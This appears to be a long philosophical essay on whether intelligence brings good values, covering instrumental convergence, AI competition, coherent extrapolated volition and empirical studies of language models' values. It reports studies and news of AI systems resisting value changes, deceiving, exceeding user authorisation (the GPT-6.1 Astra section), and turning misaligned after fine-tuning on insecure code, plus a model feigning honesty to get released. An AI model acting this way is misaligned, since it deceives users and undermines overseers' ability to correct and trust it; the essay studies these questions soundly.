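*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends more of the thesis. An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, when it can bring about a wider range of results. He proves that an agent with random goals will more often than not choose an option that offers everything the alternative does plus something else. But most real choices involve trade-offs. The corridor doesn't lead to room A, for example, so an agent that prefers room A won't take it. Tarsney concludes that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing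 its goals. An agent's choices are easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. If the corridor led to 99 rooms out of 100, the robot would take it 99% of the time.

Even the drive to keep one's goals is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require it, because dropping a goal doesn't make an agent neglect the means to any goal it has. They may be right about this, but the paperclip maximizer would still refuse to switch to preserving ecosystems.

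These results describe agents with random goals, but nobody will choose an AI's goals at random. People train AIs and keep the ones they like, and the AIs may later compete with one another. Either process could favour some goals over others.

### The argument from competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from April 2026, grants that no argument compels every mind and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible. But it predicts that in a world where AIs improve themselves and compete, the likely winners would be agents whose goals centre on intelligence itself, rather than paperclip maximizers. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that under selection, means such as self-preservation and gathering resources become ends in themselves. The essay doesn't claim that the winners would be kind to humans.

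The argument depends on how hard it would be for an AI to go on wanting paperclips. "Paperclip" is a human category for certain pieces of bent wire, and an AI that understood physics far better than we do would have to keep translating its knowledge into that category. It would have to treat paperclips as its final goal even after learning that it wanted them only because of an accident in its training. It would also have to refuse changes that would make it more adaptable, while fending off rivals that didn't have to protect such a goal.

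Even a small burden could be decisive over time. Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources, and one group's resources grow by 10% a year while the other's grow by 9% because it keeps translating everything into paperclips. After 500 years, the first group has about 96 times as much as the second.

But the paperclip maximizer might not have to grow more slowly. It could spend centuries doing science and building computers, and make paperclips later. The essay accepts this but says that competition also tests whether an agent's motives hold up over time. The motives might not hold up, but competition acts on what agents do. If two AIs put everything they have into growth, they will spread equally fast, even if one loves intelligence and the other plans to make paperclips eventually. The second might have to postpone making paperclips for as long as it had rivals, but it could go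 on wanting them.

The essay also uses humans as evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows. Our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley has led us to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and a desire for status has helped to produce rockets and abstract mathematics. These examples are good evidence that simple drives can take unexpected forms in an intelligent creature, but weaker evidence that they lead towards intelligence as the highest end. Humans have also put their intelligence into gambling and entertainment, as in Las Vegas.

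Competition doesn't always favour intelligence either. One reader of the essay pointed to the success of ants and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete clever ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That may be true, but ants have thrived for over a hundred million years without becoming clever.

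The goals that selection favors depend on who or what does the selecting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its score in training, as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that because people select AI for being useful, it tends to be submissive and even to flatter its users, whereas natural selection gave animals a drive to compete for resources. It concludes that we needn't worry about AIs wanting to enslave or exterminate us. That conclusion is too hasty, because the pi calculator has no instinct for dominance and could still want our electricity. But the paper gives a good reason to doubt that selection must lead to one kind of goal. Customers may reward an AI for doing as it is told, while competition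 with other AIs may reward it for gathering resources.

### If one agent wins early

The competition might also end before it shaped anyone's goals. An agent with a dull goal might be the first to become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a superintelligent agent without serious rivals or opposition, and prevent anyone else from competing.

The April essay treats this as the strongest objection to its argument. It answers that a singleton would still need intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its descendants. Defenders of the argument add that Rome and the British Empire dominated their worlds for a time and then declined. But those empires depended on governors and soldiers who had their own ambitions, whereas a program might be able to make exact copies of itself and check them for changes. A singleton could also use enormous intelligence to guard its paperclips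 without coming to value intelligence more than paperclips.

Some critics objected that the essay attacks a claim hardly anyone makes. Even in the strong form Yudkowsky describes, the orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, so someone can accept it and still expect competition to favour some goals over others. The critics are right about the thesis, but many readers interpret it as a broader claim. When one writer polled people online, 14 of 16 thought it meant that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one, although a reworded poll gave a different result.

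The essay lists some findings that would count against its view:

- Increasingly capable models keep the literal targets of their training even when their understanding of the world changes greatly.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping more options open.
- In complex environments, agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals.
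- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in humans or in AIs.

It adds that if a singleton locked in a narrow goal early enough, the view would be much less comforting even if it were true in the long run.

One reader found the argument plausible but had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on, partly because some of these tests measure only whether goals are stable. Goals could be unstable without drifting towards intelligence. For example, an AI trained to make paperclips might end up with the goal of making staples instead.

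### Values that change with understanding

An agent's values might also change as it learns, even if it has no rivals. The April essay draws on the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who argues that agents don't tend to divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. She thinks that growing intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones. She calls this the obliqueness thesis because it lies between the orthogonality thesis, which pictures intelligence and goals as lines at right angles, and Land's view, on which the lines coincide.

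One of her reasons is that we express our values in concepts, and learning can change those concepts. Suppose a man wants to survive and assumes that surviving means being made of the same atoms. If he then learns that carbon atoms are physically indistinguishable from one another, he has to decide what he wanted to preserve.

A paperclip maximizer would face similar decisions. It might have to decide whether a paperclip too small to hold paper still counts. One maximizer might decide that anything with the right shape counts, and another that a paperclip must be able to hold paper. Both would have refined their goals by thinking about them, but they would disagree about what to make.

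Another reason is that we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by looking only at its choices. The host of the fish dinner thought the shop was 80% likely to be open, and he scored the splendid meal at 10, the toast at 2 and the pasta at 7. Suppose another host thinks the shop is equally likely to be open or shut, but cares 1.6 times as much about how the evening goes if it is open and 0.4 times as much if it is shut. He scores the splendid meal at 16 and the toast at 0.8, so the trip averages 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 8.4, the same as for the first host. Pasta scores 11.2 if the shop is open and 2.8 if it is shut, which still averages 7. Both hosts therefore set out for the fishmonger, and we couldn't tell from their choices whether they differed in what they believed or in what they cared about.

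Taylor's arguments count against the idea of an AI that learns everything and still wants exactly what it wanted at the start, but they give less support to the hope that all agents will come to share a goal. Taylor rejects that conclusion because the mathematics of ideal agents doesn't determine the utility function. She guesses that the angle is small, meaning that intelligence and values are closely tied, but admits that it is unclear what quantity she is estimating. A maximizer that has thought hard about what counts as a paperclip may still take the prisoner's bed, so a change in values needn't be an improvement by human standards.

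### Rules that benefit everyone who follows them

Agents that never come to share a goal may still agree on rules. Suppose the maximizer and the pi calculator fight over the power station every day. The fighting wastes 30 of the 100 units of power, and each has an even chance of taking the rest, so each can expect 0.5 × 70 = 35 units. If they agree to take 50 each, both do better. They would then have a norm against taking more than half, though neither cares about the other's goal.

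Each follows the norm only while doing so serves its own goal. The maximizer could seize all 100 units one night and gain an extra 50. If that ended the agreement for good, it would then lose 15 units a day and within four days lose more than it had gained. But if it expected the power station to close the day after tomorrow, it would have no such reason to keep the agreement. Bostrom similarly warns that the pi calculator might treat people well for as long as that led to more digits, but if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn".

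The terms of an agreement also depend on how strong each side is. If the maximizer would win nine fights out of ten, it can expect 63 units from fighting and the pi calculator can expect 7. The maximizer will then refuse an even split, though both sides would gain from a deal that gave the maximizer between 63 and 93 units. If the pi calculator can't fight, the maximizer can take all 100 units without wasting any, so it gains nothing from a deal.

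Rules of this kind therefore leave out anyone who has nothing to offer and can't cause trouble. The prisoner is in that position with the guard, and so are infants and most animals. Someone stronger who cares about them can make their safety a condition of an agreement, for example by refusing to share the power station unless the maximizer leaves the prisoner his bed. But the prisoner's safety then depends on what this stronger party happens to want.

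Norms that start as bargains might become goals. People who grow up sharing food don't usually work out the consequences of a quarrel before they share it. If AIs that kept their word without calculating attracted more partners than AIs that reconsidered every promise, competition could spread honesty as a final goal. Agents would share a moral goal without an argument having persuaded them. But the process would favour honesty towards useful partners, and humans might not always be useful to AIs.

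### Agreement without contact

Some people think agents could arrive at shared norms without ever communicating. Civilisations too far apart to exchange signals, for example, could still reason about what the others will do. Bostrom mentions an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about the choices of similar agents elsewhere. It might decide to be altruistic towards them because this would be evidence that they were being altruistic too. People call such cooperation "acausal" because neither side's choice affects the other.

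In many stories about this, each civilisation simulates the other, which is simulating it in turn, and so on without end. A more recent proposal replaces the simulations with proofs, and replaces deals between two civilisations with norms for all of them. Let *x* be the statement that every civilisation in some group follows a certain norm, and let □*x* mean that they can prove *x*. Suppose that each of them will follow the norm if it can prove that a proof of *x* would be enough to make *x* true, and that they all know this about one another. A result in logic called Payor's lemma shows that they will all follow it:

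1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If *x* is true, it is true whether or not they can prove it.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). If they can prove *x*, they can also prove what follows from it by line 1.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is how we supposed they would behave.
4. □*x* → *x*. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*). They have just proved line 4, so they can prove it.
6. *x*. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

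The proposal suggests that norms about boundaries would be widely acceptable, such as a norm against entering someone's home, or visiting an inhabited planet, without consent. Many kinds of creature might understand the idea of a boundary, since cells have membranes, people have skin and countries have borders.

However, the proof works for any norm, including "make paperclips", so the civilisations can't use it to choose one. Line 3 also assumes that each civilisation is willing to follow the norm if the others will. A civilisation of paperclip maximizers would be willing only if it expected more paperclips as a result, and a civilisation that thought itself far more powerful than the rest might expect to gain little. Creatures that can't follow such reasoning would have no influence over which norms the others adopted. The proposal's author strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't automatically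 discover these norms and obey them.

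## What trained AI systems show about capability and values

Experiments can test whether the AIs people build develop better values as they become more capable, though they can't test every possible agent. If values do improve with capability, more capable AIs should choose more consistently, agree more about what is good, and act on it. It should also be hard to remove their good values through training.

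Nearly all the evidence comes from large language models. These learn to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, and companies then train them further to be helpful and harmless. Agreement among them is therefore hard to interpret. It may reflect their similar training, and it is only weak evidence of how differently trained systems would answer.

### Do more capable models want the same things?

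Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first, and then looked for a utility function that fitted each model's choices. A "preference" here is only a tendency to choose one thing over another.

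The method gives every outcome *x* an average score μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency in the model's choices. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))), where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the parrot averages 2, the property right averages 1 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

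A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has circular preferences, which no utility function can fit exactly. If a model chose at random, about a quarter of all triples of options would be circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% were. Models that did better on a general-knowledge exam also had more similar utility scores.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text. Someone who expects intelligence to lead all minds to the same values could instead take the agreement as support for that view. To separate the two explanations, we would need capable models that had learned from something other than human writing.

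Some of the values they found were not admirable. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less drawn to coercive power, which is reassuring, but they were also more opposed to having their values changed, like Gandhi in the thought experiment where he refuses the pill.

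Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that the preferences were so orderly. If a model prefers a clean river to a new library, it should also prefer an even cleaner river to the library. To test this, they built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and had models compare every version with the same 30 other outcomes. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of cases were consistent, meaning that no version did worse than a version below it on the ladder. The models could nonetheless tell which versions were better, since they nearly always picked the better one when comparing two from the same ladder directly.

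The test is strict, because one small dip counts as a failure. A model that got each of a ladder's six steps right 92% of the time would get the whole ladder right only 0.92^6, or about 61%, of the time. Most of the choices did follow the general direction of the ladders. Larger models didn't reliably do better, which is more damaging to the hope that capability brings coherence. With reasoning switched off, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25%, 54% and 41%. Letting them reason before answering raised the scores to 58%, 74% and 59%.

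In both studies, the models only had to name the option they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. When choosing which questions to answer, more capable models made fewer circular choices (such as picking A over B, B over C and C over A), though the trend weakened when the researchers left out models that strongly favoured one position on the page. The models ranked types of question quite similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings. For professional tasks, the correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6.

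The models preferred abstract reflection to actual questions from people. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and they also tended to avoid making ethical judgments. These shared preferences would be surprising if growing intelligence were leading the models towards the moral truth.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' moral judgments with people's, using *Moral Machine* dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. It reports that a model with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, is about 21% closer to human preferences. At that rate, a model would need to be about a thousand times as large to halve its distance from human preferences.

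Kirgis (2025) found the opposite trend in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. He asked models from six companies to rate 116 minor wrongs that a representative sample of Americans had already rated, such as copying a classmate's exam answers or taking a father's car after curfew. The companies' models differed systematically, and the more capable ones were generally further from the American average. They put more weight on care and fairness and less on loyalty and authority. Kirgis calls the results preliminary, partly because he used few questions and only one human sample.

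The two studies examined different things, so both could be right. But neither can show whether the models' values are improving. If there are moral truths that most people have missed, a model that found them would move away from the average human answer, and so would a model with a new bias.

### Good answers and good conduct

The prison guard could explain why taking the blanket is cruel, and he still takes it. Language models' answers can likewise be poor predictors of what the models do.

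Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models well enough to predict about 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, supposedly for a competition in which a sponsor would pay for some outcome if the piece won. A person who badly wanted the outcome would presumably try harder. Judges who didn't know what the sponsor had promised picked the piece written for a preferred outcome over one written for a dispreferred outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

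The models could do better work, because just urging them to try hard produced the winning piece 76.8% of the time. They also wrote worse when the sponsor would pay for something plainly harmful than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor. So some consequences affected their work, but the preferences they revealed by choosing A or B had no detectable effect, and may be more like opinions than motives.

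The gap also appears when models act on their own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, concludes that models that score well on tests of moral judgment can act destructively when their goals conflict or they come under social pressure. Wang and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which models agreed almost perfectly about their values, far more than people do, but often did not act in line with them.

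*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) offers evidence on whether intelligence leads to true moral beliefs. It put misleading pressure on nine models after they had answered a question correctly. On factual questions they gave in about 32% of the time, and the more capable models gave in less. On moral questions they gave in about 37% of the time, and capability made no difference. The sample is small, and the moral results depend on someone's judgment of which answers were correct. Still, if getting better at facts automatically made a model better at morality, we would expect the more capable models to give in less on moral questions too.

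### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on code with security holes. Companies use this kind of training, called fine-tuning, to adapt a model to a particular job. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that it wanted to harm people and take over the world. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

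In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that the original researchers chose because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the effect disappeared in a control where the same faulty code appeared in an educational setting, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Later attempts to repeat the control gave less clear results.

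Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models, using 240 unfinished sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, the same model wrote that it would go after the betrayer with a gun.

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 other models did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the effect tended to be larger in bigger models, with a correlation of 0.67. A few very large models account for most of that trend, so it is weak evidence that size makes a model more vulnerable, and it doesn't support the idea that size protects a model's good conduct.

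The effect appeared in seven of the training runs on the open models. In five of those, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping earlier, when the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. But all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and stopping early enough to prevent this would have meant losing much of what the training was meant to teach.

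### Where a model's motives come from

Bad code may have this effect because the model has already learned about bad characters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to kinds of character, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. A little further training on harmless examples could also reverse the misalignment, even when the examples were unrelated to ethics.

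In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such patterns in four openly available models. Strengthening a single pattern could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text that matched the patterns and found stories about villains and domination. The models seem to have learned how villains behave from human writing, just as they learned how decent people behave. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found three components in the same places in separately fine-tuned models, and the components' activity in one model could partly replace their activity in another. This fits the idea that different kinds of harmful training draw on something the models had in common from the start.

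The behavioural selection model explains more generally how training could fail to determine a model's motives. Training strengthens whatever inside the model produces the desired behaviour. Suppose a company rewards a model for telling customers the truth about a kettle. The model might tell the truth because it cares about honesty, because it wants a high score, or because it wants the company to release it so that it can pursue some other goal. If all three motives lead to the same answers, training rewards them equally, and the company can't tell from the answers which motive the model has.

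The motive a model acquires depends partly on what it had already learned. A narrow habit of writing bad code and a generally villainous character would both produce insecure code, so training on that code could strengthen either. Similarly, training a model to be honest about kettles might strengthen a generally decent character. But training selects for the behaviour trainers reward, and motives that aren't good can also produce it.

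### A better worker that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. As Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes exceeded what users had authorised without asking them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. Yet the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to leave them unfinished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

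Greater capability wasn't enough to make the model behave acceptably in this case. The same persistence that helps a model finish a difficult job may also lead it to go past a limit. But the comparison involves only two models, and someone who expects moral insight to emerge only at a much higher level of intelligence can say that GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't reached it. Nothing we observe in current models can refute that. However, these models don't show the improvement beginning, so the expectation has to rest on some other argument.

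### Does having goals lead to morality?

A more hopeful argument starts from the fact that any goal makes an agent value some things more than others. The paperclip maximizer, for example, values wire more than sawdust. It must also decide whether to risk all its paperclips on a plan that might produce many more. Human morality may have developed from similar decisions, as people balanced hunger, love for their children and other evolved drives. An AI with many goals might then develop a morality somewhat like ours.

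Having many goals might also make an AI cautious. By the most pessimistic calculation, finding the best balance among 1,000 goals would take 2^1000 steps, a number with 302 digits, so the AI might never get as far as doing something drastic.

But the maximizer's ranking doesn't make it moral, because deciding which risks are justified only helps it choose between ways of getting more paperclips. Even under the argument, the final goal may need no justification. A busy agent also doesn't have to compare every combination of its goals before it acts, just as people with many goals take short cuts and still start wars.

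The argument is more convincing about what training tends to produce. In the computer game *Minecraft*, rewarding an AI only for finishing the game usually fails, because the AI almost never gets that far by chance. Programmers do better by also rewarding it for exploring and collecting resources, so the agents that succeed have been trained to pursue those things for their own sake. Some goals may be much easier than others to build into a capable AI, even if almost any goal is possible in principle. But an AI that loved exploring and collecting resources might not care about the people already using those resources.

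## What follows for morality and for the goals given to an AI

Even if no moral argument moves every possible mind, the prison guard could still have acted wrongly. Nihilists deny that he did, because they think nothing is right or wrong. Relativists say that an act is right or wrong only by some agent's values, so taking the blanket is wrong by most people's values and may be fine by the guard's. On a third view, "right" names a fixed standard that human minds pick out, and the guard's act falls short of it whatever he values.

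Nihilism follows if a true moral claim has to persuade everyone, but we don't require that of true claims in arithmetic. Nihilism also gives little help to anyone who has to act. A nihilist who runs the prison must still decide whether to dismiss the guard, and she will presumably decide based on what she cares about. She can reply that an unhelpful view may be true, but then we need some reason to believe it other than the guard's indifference.

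Relativism has trouble with changes in a person's values. An Arbital article describes a hypothetical pill that would make you think it right to murder twelve-year-olds in secret. If what is right for you depends on your values at the time, the murders would be right for you once you had taken the pill, and you could conclude that the pill was harmless. A relativist can say that you should judge the pill by your current values, which condemn the murders. But she still has to say that after taking it you would be acting rightly by your new standard, and that no other standard would have more authority over you.

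### Six apples

Suppose there are six apples on a table. The number isn't a matter of opinion, even though no apple is labelled "6". It is the result of applying a procedure, counting, to what is on the table. You can miscount and correct yourself. There were six apples before anyone entered the room, and there would still be six if a pill made you count seven.

Arbital suggests that rightness works in the same way, except that the procedure is far more complicated and our brains carry it out imperfectly. If humans had evolved differently, our brains might have followed another procedure and we might have used the word "right" for something else, but the procedure we do follow would still have the same result. Similarly, the pebble-sorters call prime heaps correct because of their particular history, but 8 wouldn't become prime if they came to prefer heaps of 8.

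The proposed procedure is extrapolated volition, which works out what a person would want if they knew more, considered more arguments and understood themselves better. For example, if a friend asks you for orange juice and you find only lemonade in the refrigerator, you bring the lemonade because you think she would want it if she knew there was no orange juice. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what feuds do to a civilisation. A man who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might change his mind if he could see how bitter he feels towards the people who wear them.

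The procedure starts with what we value now, such as life, health, knowledge and pleasure, and revises the list as valid arguments would lead us to revise it. It needs a way to tell valid arguments from things that only change minds, since a superintelligence might find a pattern of rotating spirals that altered a person's values without giving any reason. Arbital proposes using the tests of validity that we would endorse.

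Gandhi's pill shows why the standard stays fixed. Let E(*m*) stand for what a mind *m* would value after extrapolation, and let *m*₀ be Gandhi's mind today. When he calls something right, he means that E(*m*₀) favours it. The pill would give him a different mind, *m*₁, and E(*m*₁) might favour killing. But the pill wouldn't change E(*m*₀), which depends on the mind he has today. Gandhi can therefore say truly that killing would be wrong even if the pill made him want to kill.

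Now imagine a pill that made everyone enjoy the prisoner's shivering, and suppose that our extrapolated values condemn the guard.

| View | Is taking the blanket wrong now? | Would it be wrong after everyone took the pill? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nihilism | No | No |
| Relativism | By most people's values, perhaps not by the guard's | Not by anyone's values |
| Fixed standard | Yes | Yes |

Arbital counts the fixed-standard view as a kind of moral realism, because it allows moral claims to be true when nobody believes them. A critic could fairly call it relativism with the speaker's present standard held fixed, since the standard that "wrong" refers to depends on the speaker's mind. If the guard's extrapolated values differ from yours, you and he may mean different things by "wrong", and you may both be saying something true. Arbital calls it unlikely that all humans have exactly the same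 standard in mind.

The philosopher G. E. Moore's open question argument raises another doubt. If "good" simply meant "what I would want after extrapolation", it would be silly to ask whether what I would want after extrapolation is good, and it doesn't seem silly. Arbital replies that two descriptions can refer to the same thing even when that isn't obvious. A pebble-sorter who had just learned about prime numbers could sensibly wonder whether every prime heap was correct, and it might take her years to see that it was. This defeats the claim that goodness can't be what I would want after extrapolation, but we would still need evidence that it is.

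### When extrapolation gives no answer

Counting six apples gives the same total in any order, but the result of extrapolating someone's values may depend on the order in which she hears arguments. Suppose a woman who is unsure about eating meat will hear one argument about animal pain and another about her family's traditions. If she hears about the pain first, the appeal to tradition sounds like an excuse, but if she hears about tradition first, the argument about pain sounds like an attack on her grandparents. The order determines what she ends up valuing, so E(*m*₀) gives no single answer about meat, and "the right thing to eat" may refer to nothing, like "the largest prime number".

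Ten arguments can be heard in 3,628,800 different orders, and people's values on every subject might depend on the order they heard. If so, the fixed-standard view, which was meant to save morality from nihilism, would have the strange implication that nothing is right, even though people would still have values and choices to make.

Its defenders can keep any verdict that survives every order. If all 3,628,800 orders leave the woman condemning the guard, then taking the blanket is wrong, even if the question about meat has no answer. Similarly, someone whose preferences among pizza toppings go in a circle has no favourite, but she still wants the pizza without poison. I think the verdict against cruelty for fun is more likely to survive than most moral verdicts, but nobody can run the extrapolation to check.

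### A question the AI can compute

An AI that searches for a goal without any standard finds nothing it can use, so its builders have to tell it what to look for. Telling it to do what is "right" isn't enough unless something in the machine determines what the word refers to. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says the builders must supply "an actual computable question", and gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron, one believing it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Each would object to an AI with the other's number built in, and a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ would satisfy neither. But they could agree to build an AI that weighs evidence by the rules of probability and favours simple explanations, because both accept that method.

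The builders could base the AI's moral goals either on what people want or on what is good. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, call the first kind of target psychological and the second normative. Social scientists already know how to measure preferences, and engineers can train machines to predict them, but no instrument detects goodness. Still, what people want could be the wrong target, because some people are sadists and humanity's moral record is poor.

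### What humanity would want

In Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI works out what everyone now alive would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does, and understood and controlled themselves better. It then acts where most of them would want the same thing. For example, it prevents people from being turned into paperclips if nearly everyone would object to that, but lets them choose their own pizza toppings if they would still disagree about toppings.

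CEV is meant to keep an AI's builders from imposing their own tastes. A programmer who gives everyone a volcano lair because he likes them is being a jerk to people who don't want one, even though he isn't being selfish. CEV is also meant to avoid fixing one era's ideals in place forever. The ancient Greeks, for example, could have asked a superintelligence for whatever changes in their values would come from learning facts and hearing more arguments.

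The procedure can weigh how strongly people want something, not just how many want it. Suppose 95 people would each slightly prefer a future in which animals suffer, with a strength of 1, and 5 people would each oppose it with a strength of 30. If the procedure adds up these strengths, the opposition wins by 150 to 95. But the outcome depends on how the builders combine people's wants, and some methods give very bad results.

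One method borrows Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which delegates for different moral theories bargain with one another. If the talks fail, a randomly chosen delegate, the "random dictator", decides everything. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and the other 99% value a heaven at 1, an empty future at 0 and the hell at −100. Failed talks would give the 99% an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, so they would do slightly better to give the 1% every resource in exchange for leaving out the hell, which is worth 0 to them. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this problem, and Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that it rules out the random dictator. He added that anyone who might miss such a flaw, potentially including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

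Majorities can be dangerous too. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* observes that in ordinary politics, 51% of the people can't suddenly oppress the other 49% without harm or risk to themselves. If they barely care about persecuting the minority, they won't start a civil war over it. An AI that guaranteed them victory would remove that restraint, and even a faint preference for persecution might then be enough for them to act on it.

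In the October 2026 podcast *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argued that Yudkowsky hadn't properly taken humanity's consent into account. Her host, Shapira, replied that CEV already includes it. Elmore has a point, because a patient who would agree to an operation if she knew more still hasn't agreed to it. But if people's extrapolated wishes include being asked first, an AI that followed CEV correctly would ask them.

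Arbital doesn't recommend CEV for anyone's first advanced AI, because it is too complicated to get right on the first attempt. Checking the result is also a problem, because builders who can reject an answer and run the procedure again can keep going until they get one they like. After a dozen attempts, the version they accept may be the first one whose remaining flaws they can't see. But if they don't check, they may never notice a mistake.

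### Telling the AI to do what is right

Bostrom discussed CEV and an alternative he called moral rightness in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The hope, as Häggström (2014) explains in a commentary on the book, is that a superintelligence might succeed where humans have struggled. Its builders would tell it to do what is morally right, and it would use its command of language to work out what they meant. According to a reader's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), an AI that found no suitable moral truths that hold for everyone would follow CEV instead or shut itself down.

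Unlike Yudkowsky's plan of the 1990s, this proposal doesn't need moral truths to motivate the AI, because the builders supply the motive. But the result still depends on whether moral realism is true. If there are moral truths that hold for everyone, the AI may find and follow them even where humans never would. If there aren't, the AI falls back on CEV or switches itself off. And if Arbital is right that "right" names a standard fixed by each speaker's mind, the AI might conclude that there is no single standard for everyone and so fall back on CEV.

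CEV doesn't require a view on moral realism. If there are moral truths, and people would come to see them and care about them, CEV will reflect them. But people might see them and still prefer something else, and then the AI would do what they prefer. If the truth were that humans should give up most of their comforts for the sake of insects, an AI following CEV might never help the insects, while one that aimed at moral rightness might take away our comforts despite our protests.

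The AI could also be mistaken about whether moral truths exist. It might convince itself of a false morality and act on it efficiently, or overlook a true one and fall back when it shouldn't have. Suppose it is 70% confident that morality requires it to replace humanity with a larger number of blissful minds, and 30% confident that there are no moral truths. Someone has to decide in advance whether 70% is enough to act on, because the AI can't use moral truth to settle the question while it is still unsure whether there is any.

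### Whether reflective people would agree

CEV needs people to agree after reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) concludes that, in good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any goal, so people can agree on their value today while disagreeing about what ultimately matters. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both fund hospitals. With far better technology, the first might want to fill the future with undifferentiated bliss, in which nobody has many preferences to satisfy. Forethought compares people to walkers who set off from one spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after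 a hundred miles. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, so people's views may yet move much further apart.

Moral progress is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. We approve of modern values partly because they shaped us. Some past improvements also happened because mistreated people protested and organised, which mistreated animals such as chickens can't do.

Forethought then argues that if realism is true, the correct morality would probably strike most people as alien. If moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, people may avoid learning the truth, as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't motivate, people may learn the truth and carry on as before. If realism is false, Forethought argues, nothing outside people's own values would lead them to agree. Two people could both become utilitarians who care only about pleasure and still disagree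 about which of countless possible experiences are best. They could also disagree about how to reflect, such as how much weight to give simplicity or their first intuitions.

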